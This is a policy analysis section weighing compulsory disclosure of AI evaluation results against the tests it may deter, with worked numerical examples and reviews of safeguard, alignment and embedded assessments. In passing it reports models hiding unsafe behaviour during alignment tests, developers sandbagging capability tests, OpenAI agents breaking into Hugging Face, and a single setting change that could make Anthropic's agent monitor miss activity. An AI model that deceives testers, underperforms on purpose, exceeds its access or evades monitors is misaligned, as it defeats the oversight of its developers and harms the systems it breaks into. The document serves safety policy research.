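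*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes heavy use of inference. The second model would fall below both the European and Californian thresholds. The figures are illustrative, and the saving surely varies between tasks. But *Beyond Training* also compared the existing threshold rules and found that none imposes any duty tied to inference.

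Evaluation results can go out of date in the same way. A developer might honestly report that its model failed a difficult cybersecurity test at release, when it had a few minutes of computing time for each attempt. A year later, users might give the same model several hours per attempt. The entry in the results database would still be correct, but readers who relied on it would underestimate the danger.

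*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests widening the measure to a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a model with a tenth of another's training compute would get the same score if it used ten times as much compute for inference. But inference compute depends on the user and can change from one question to the next, so the developer can't report a single figure for it when training ends.

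Some proposed international treaties partly address the problem by setting a separate limit for later training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and later training above 10^23. The separate limit would cover some improvements that a single threshold misses, but not those that come from inference alone.

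*Beyond Training* still describes training thresholds as a useful first filter for models that deserve a closer look. To keep published test results current, a rule would also have to require retesting when a model already in use is given much more computing time or better tools.

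## Weighing fewer runs against better information for each type of evaluation

Even a disclosure rule that every developer obeys can leave people worse informed if it stops tests they would have learned from. Dahm and colleagues work out when this happens by comparing a compulsory register and results database with no rule, assuming that readers think no worse of a company that publishes nothing.

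### When a disclosure rule leaves readers better informed

Some trials go ahead under either policy. Readers then see a good result with or without the rule, and the rule adds the bad ones. The chance that a trial shows a product to be bad is x(1 − q), where x is again the chance of a clear answer and q the product's perceived quality. If V₀ is the value to society of finding out that a bad product is bad, the rule brings an average gain per trial of

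x(1 − q)V₀.

Other trials go ahead only if there is no rule. When the rule stops them, readers lose the good results but not the bad ones, which the companies would have hidden anyway. If V₁ is the value of finding out that a good product is good, the average loss per trial is

xqV₁.

The rule does not affect trials that are too expensive under either policy. The only assumption in these formulas is that less uncertainty is better.

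This numerical example is not in the paper. Suppose 1,000 companies have one product each, and perceived quality varies evenly from 0 to 1. Profit is again 100q² million dollars, and a trial costs $15 million and gives a clear answer 80% of the time. As before, companies run trials when perceived quality is between about 0.195 and 0.888 with no rule, and between 0.25 and 0.75 under full transparency.

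| | No rule | Full transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 693 | 500 |
| Good results published | 300 | 200 |
| Bad results published | 0 | 200 |
| Bad results hidden | 254 | 0 |
| Inconclusive trials | 139 | 100 |
| Fall in readers' expected squared error | 33% | 55% |

The rule reduces the number of trials by 28%, but readers see 400 clear results instead of 300, with 100 fewer good results and 200 more bad ones. If results of the same kind are equally valuable, having no rule is better only when a bad result is worth less than about half as much as a good one.

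The last row of the table shows how far readers' opinions are from the truth, using squared error to give large mistakes more weight. If readers give a good product an 80% chance of being good, they are off by 0.2, and the squared error is 0.04. The rule does even better by this measure because most of the good results it removes would have corrected only small errors. Of the 100 lost good results, 91 concern products that readers already thought at least 75% likely to be good. A bad result for a product that readers thought 50% likely to be good corrects a much larger error.

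The value of a result also depends on whether it changes what people do. Suppose people use a product if they think it is more likely to be good than bad. With no rule, published results lead them to use 85 good products they would otherwise have avoided. Under full transparency, published results lead them to use 75 such products and to stop using 75 bad ones.

Having no rule is better if people refuse to use anything until they are 90% sure of it. Bad results then change nothing, because people were not using those products anyway, and the 300 good results are more useful than 200. If people use everything until someone shows that it is bad, only bad results matter, and full transparency reveals all of them. A new drug stays off the market until trials support it. AI models are closer to the second case, since American and European rules generally let developers release them without an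 authority's approval. Bad results can therefore change more decisions about AI models than about drugs awaiting approval.

The result is sensitive to the cost of a trial. At a cost of 5, the rule stops only 4% of trials and is the better policy if a bad result is worth at least 8% of a good one. At a cost of 18, it stops half of them, and a bad result would have to be worth at least 15% more than a good one for the rule to be better. Above 20, the rule stops every trial, though without it some companies would pay as much as 30.

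Trials that often fail to give a clear answer have the same effect as expensive ones. If a trial costs 15 and gives a clear answer only half the time, no company runs it under full transparency, while 447 of the 1,000 run it with no rule.

Dahm and colleagues list three things that favour disclosure: cheaper or more conclusive trials, more products of uncertain quality, and more valuable bad results. Their model does not include harm caused by publication itself. If good and bad results are equally valuable but publishing a bad one also helps criminals, full transparency remains the better policy in the example only when that harm offsets less than half of the bad result's value.

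### How the four types of evaluation compare

Disclosure is more likely to make an AI developer skip an evaluation than a training run, so the table treats each evaluation as the equivalent of a drug trial. The table's entries are rough judgements, and two evaluations of the same type can differ widely.

| | Capability benchmark | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Alignment evaluation | Safeguard test |
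|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before the test | Low if earlier models were similar | High near a danger threshold | High | High for new kinds of attack |
| Cost | Low | Low if automated, high with human participants | High if testers need internal access | Low for known attacks, high for skilled testers |
| How clear the result is | Usually clear | A score may not predict real harm | A failure is clear, a pass much less so | A pass covers only the attacks tried |
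| Value of bad news | Moderate | Very high | Very high | High if someone can fix the fault |
| Harm from publishing | Low | Moderate | Low, unless the test itself leaks | High if the attacks are included |

For capability benchmarks, developers would have to report scores they now leave out, such as those of discarded variants. The rule should deter few of these tests, because they are cheap and developers need the scores for their own work. Developers would be most likely to drop benchmarks whose results everyone could guess.

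Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the more test material is public, the harder it is to establish that a model didn't train on it. A database can avoid this problem by publishing scores and methods while keeping some questions secret.

Dangerous-capability evaluations are harder to interpret. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes a gap between what evaluations measure and what is needed to estimate the risks of advanced AI. Most evaluations use simplified conditions that make models easy to compare, whereas a real attacker adapts and has to complete many steps. Some studies come closer to real conditions by giving inexperienced hackers a model and measuring how much better they do at a set task. These studies cost more than automated tests because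 they need human participants.

A disclosure rule deters the most tests when results are unclear and testing is expensive. But a warning that a model can help with a biological weapon is far more valuable than a finding that another model can't. Regulators therefore have good reason to make biological weapons evaluations compulsory, instead of only requiring developers that choose to run them to publish the results.

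### When a dangerous result is also an advertisement

In the drug model, profit always rises as a product's test results improve. This assumption doesn't fit dangerous-capability results. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in its safety framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Such a rating makes the model more attractive to security firms that look for weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI also claims on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the model leads the field in cybersecurity.

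Because of the same rating, OpenAI also limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests. Other developers have lost sales in similar ways. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. After officials found that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, OpenAI then had to delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers.

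A developer's profit may therefore rise with its model's cyber score until the score is high enough that officials or the developer itself must restrict access, and fall after that. This undermines a sceptical reader's reasoning. Suppose 30 developers test their models, and ten get weak scores, ten get scores strong enough to impress customers, and ten get scores high enough to bring restrictions. If only the middle ten publish, a reader who sees no score knows that the model is either weak or dangerous, with even odds. A drug company's silence is never that ambiguous. Even well-informed readers therefore can't rely on scepticism in place of a compulsory rule here.

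Developers also have reasons to distort these scores in either direction. A developer that wants to avoid restrictions could test its model half-heartedly, while one that sells to security firms could test it with every available tool. A database of dangerous-capability results would need to record how hard the testers tried, and an outsider would need to check that record.

### Alignment tests that a model can pass for the wrong reason

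A failed alignment evaluation is strong evidence of a problem, but a pass is weak evidence of safety. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so a pass could even be a sign of deception.

This imbalance affects what a developer gains from testing. Suppose the drug company's figures still apply, with perceived quality at 0.5, but the test can only find faults and catches 80% of bad models. The chance of a pass is 60%, and a pass raises perceived quality to 0.83. The developer gains 16.7 on average if it must publish every result, or 26.7 if it can hide a failure.

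If the test catches only 30% of bad models, a pass raises perceived quality to 0.59. The average gain drops to 4.4 with compulsory publication and 8.2 without it. A developer would pay 6 for this test only if it could hide a failure. Better tests would therefore give readers more information and reduce the deterrent effect of compulsory publication.

Alignment results also need outside checks. Navaie examined ten research papers on alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and because the sample is small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. He also sampled research papers rather than developers' test reports, but his finding suggests that a database of alignment results would at first consist largely of claims that nobody else had verified. Nine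 of the ten papers discussed their limitations, so carelessness alone does not explain the missing checks.

Despite these weaknesses, the case for a rule that reveals bad results is strongest for alignment evaluations. Few people outside the company can discover that an unreleased model deceives its developer, and the failure may matter to other companies that use similar training methods.

### Safeguard tests and the harm from publishing them

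The direct risk of publication is greatest for safeguard tests, because a full report would explain how to get round a model's protections. The benchmark by Maple and colleagues, published by the industry consortium MLCommons, shows how testers handle this risk. The testers sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They then altered the same requests using known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%.

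Results for single models were harder to interpret. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the altered requests than to the plain ones. They may have been robust, misunderstood the altered requests, or refused because they recognised the style of a jailbreak. The automated judges also tended to classify safe responses as unsafe.

Maple and colleagues published an overall grade for each model, but gave results for each kind of harm only as an average over all eight models. They withheld the altered requests, the computer code and the names of the attacks, though authorised auditors and researchers can see them. They treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. They also withheld each model's results by kind of harm for a statistical reason, because 24 original requests for each kind and judges that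 made too many errors didn't allow a reliable margin of error.

Decisions about publication differed even among the most sensitive subjects. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than the average over all models. For child sexual exploitation, experts in child safety advised that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to it, and the consortium expects to publish those results once it can state their accuracy. The decision to publish therefore depends on who could use the information and what they could do with it, as well as on how serious the harm is.

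A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a weakness before the report appears, but nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A working attack on those copies may stay useful to criminals for as long as they use the model.

### What society loses when a run doesn't happen

In the drug model, a trial that doesn't happen is always a loss, but a training run that doesn't happen isn't always one, because the AI system it would have produced might have been dangerous as well as useful.

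From one point of view, research loses something whenever a run is deterred. The model might have helped scientists, and other developers might have learned from it even if it failed. Outsiders can study open-weight models more freely than any others, so deterring those runs could harm research more than it harms the market. OpenAI also regards a slower pace as a loss. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", in a statement quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

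On one view, fewer or later training runs would give society time to prepare. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The signatories, as quoted by Reece (2026), argue that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. They ask the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

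The letter's signatories did not ask for fewer runs straight away. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reads it as a request to prepare for later coordination. Someone who agrees with the letter might welcome the loss of a run, depending on which run it was.

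A disclosure rule is a poor way to choose which training runs to stop, because it stops those from which developers expect the smallest surplus, and these need not be the most dangerous. A leading company that expects to earn billions from its next model will carry on, perhaps with fewer competitors behind it. The rule does have the advantage over voluntary restraint that it applies to all the companies it covers at once. This matters in the situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes, where a company that slows down alone would lose ground to its competitors.

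The median forecast quoted earlier was for 81 released models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. If disclosure stopped eight of the training runs behind them, the other 73 would still produce test results. By a rough calculation, the rule would then be worthwhile if, on average, a lost run was worth less than nine times the extra information from a run that went ahead. If disclosure stopped only one run, the threshold would be 80 times.

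People who want slower progress see the loss of some runs as a benefit of the rule, in addition to the better information. That holds only if the rule stops runs. If developers respond by training the same models and skipping the tests, the pace stays the same and everyone knows less about the risks.

Disclosure may help a deliberate slowdown more by providing information than by deterring large runs. Governments that agreed to limit large runs would need to know which runs were under way. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors working inside AI companies could check whether the companies complied with such an agreement.

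### Confidential notice and legal protection

Confidential notice avoids the loss of reputation that deters developers, but officials can act on the warnings they receive, which restores some of the deterrence. After the restrictions on GPT-5.6, a developer may reasonably fear a confidential report of dangerous capabilities more than a bad review in the press.

Confidential findings can also become public unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, which a US federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* proposed legal protection for companies that report a risk in good faith before they have a fix. Jackson and colleagues report that participants also supported a trusted body outside government and industry. The participants' example was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting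 System, which exists because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators.

Legal protection makes bad news less damaging to the developer without hiding it from the recipient. But if it also shielded companies from claims over harm they had caused, it could give them less reason to be careful. A narrower protection would cover only the act of reporting.

### Publishing later

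Delaying disclosure reduces deterrence because a bad result does less commercial damage when people learn of it near the end of a product's life. Dahm and colleagues mention delay but leave its effects to later research. Their model can be extended to estimate those effects.

Suppose each product from the 1,000 companies sells evenly over two years. A company may publish a good result at once, while the trial and any bad result stay confidential for the first year. A bad result then costs the company half as much as it would under immediate publication. Companies run 628 trials, compared with 500 under immediate publication and 693 with no rule. Readers get 266 good results at once and 236 bad ones a year late.

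Delay therefore brings out more bad results in total than immediate publication, which produced 200, because companies avoid fewer trials, but the late results are less useful. If waiting a year halves the value of a bad result, delay is the best of the three policies when a prompt bad result is worth between about 0.3 and 0.8 times as much as a good one. Immediate publication is best if a prompt bad result is worth more than that, and having no rule is best if it is worth less.

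For capability benchmarks, a short delay could be a sensible compromise because bad news is only moderately valuable, but a full year would be too long. For safeguard tests, the developer of a hosted model needs only enough time to fix the weakness. A delay is hardest to justify for alignment failures and dangerous capabilities, since the harm could occur during the wait.

### Giving different readers different amounts of detail

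Disclosure can also vary by reader. Navaie proposes four levels: researchers could publish everything, publish with sensitive parts removed, share the full material only with vetted outsiders, or announce that the material exists and release it later. He compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial plans and side effects but not how they make the drug.

Such a system gives developers an excuse to hide embarrassing results. To prevent this, Navaie would have a small committee, including independent members, approve each restriction. Its members would sign a form stating who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the misuse is, whether removing some details would be enough, and when to review the decision. A public log would name the members and describe the kind of material they had withheld. Anyone could challenge a restriction, and at least half of the committee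 hearing the challenge would have to be new members.

Like a trial register, the log would show that a result existed, so readers could tell a result withheld for safety from a test that never happened. But if developers restrict only alarming results, attackers can infer from a restricted entry that the model is dangerous. A rule could avoid this by restricting the same details for every model, whatever the result, and publishing the same kind of broad rating for each.

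Readers also need different amounts of detail. Customers can use a benchmark score without seeing the questions, and a broad danger rating without knowing which weapon the test concerned. Researchers who want to check an alignment result need the model's full answers, because a developer's summary could leave out the failures. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe similarly favoured sharing general conclusions widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies.

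### Assessors inside the company

If outside assessors have roughly the same access as employees, people outside the company can also find its problems. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment. In the first one, in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents its employees use. The staff member found that changing a single software setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the monitoring was likely to miss it. METR said this would have been hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

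The second assessment concerned OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They could not question the model involved or look directly at some of the relevant data. Anthropic's chief executive has since promised assessors continuing access, and OpenAI's chief executive has promised them access similar to an employee's.

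How much this helps depends on who decides when an assessment takes place. Charnock and colleagues warn that if each assessment needs the company's consent, companies may agree more readily when they expect a good result, which would bring back selective reporting at an earlier stage. They also worry that purely voluntary assessments could expose the companies that take part, but not those that refuse, to lawsuits and bad publicity. They prefer to give assessors a permanent presence, with a detailed public report at least every three months. A developer would then have to end the arrangement to skip a test it expected to go badly.

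Companies would keep a narrow right to remove sensitive information from the reports, but not findings that merely look bad. The assessors would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also discuss a looser arrangement, in which an exit clause would let a company block publication but the assessment's purpose and dates would stay public.

An exit clause that lets a company block a report is like a rule that drug trials must be registered but publishing their results is voluntary. Because the assessment is still listed, readers can treat a blocked report as bad news, especially since the company could have removed any trade secrets instead of blocking the whole report. The clause therefore does less harm than it seems to, provided that someone checks the list of assessments for missing reports.

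Embedded assessments suit alignment evaluations best, because the evidence is often inside the company and a short test from outside may miss it. They add little to a capability benchmark that anyone can run on a released model. They are also expensive, because companies must vet and supervise the assessors, who may learn trade secrets by accident. Companies could reuse some of the work in the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that California already requires from large developers. Few organisations have qualified staff to send, and for the few companies that train the largest models, this shortage may be a tighter limit than the cost.
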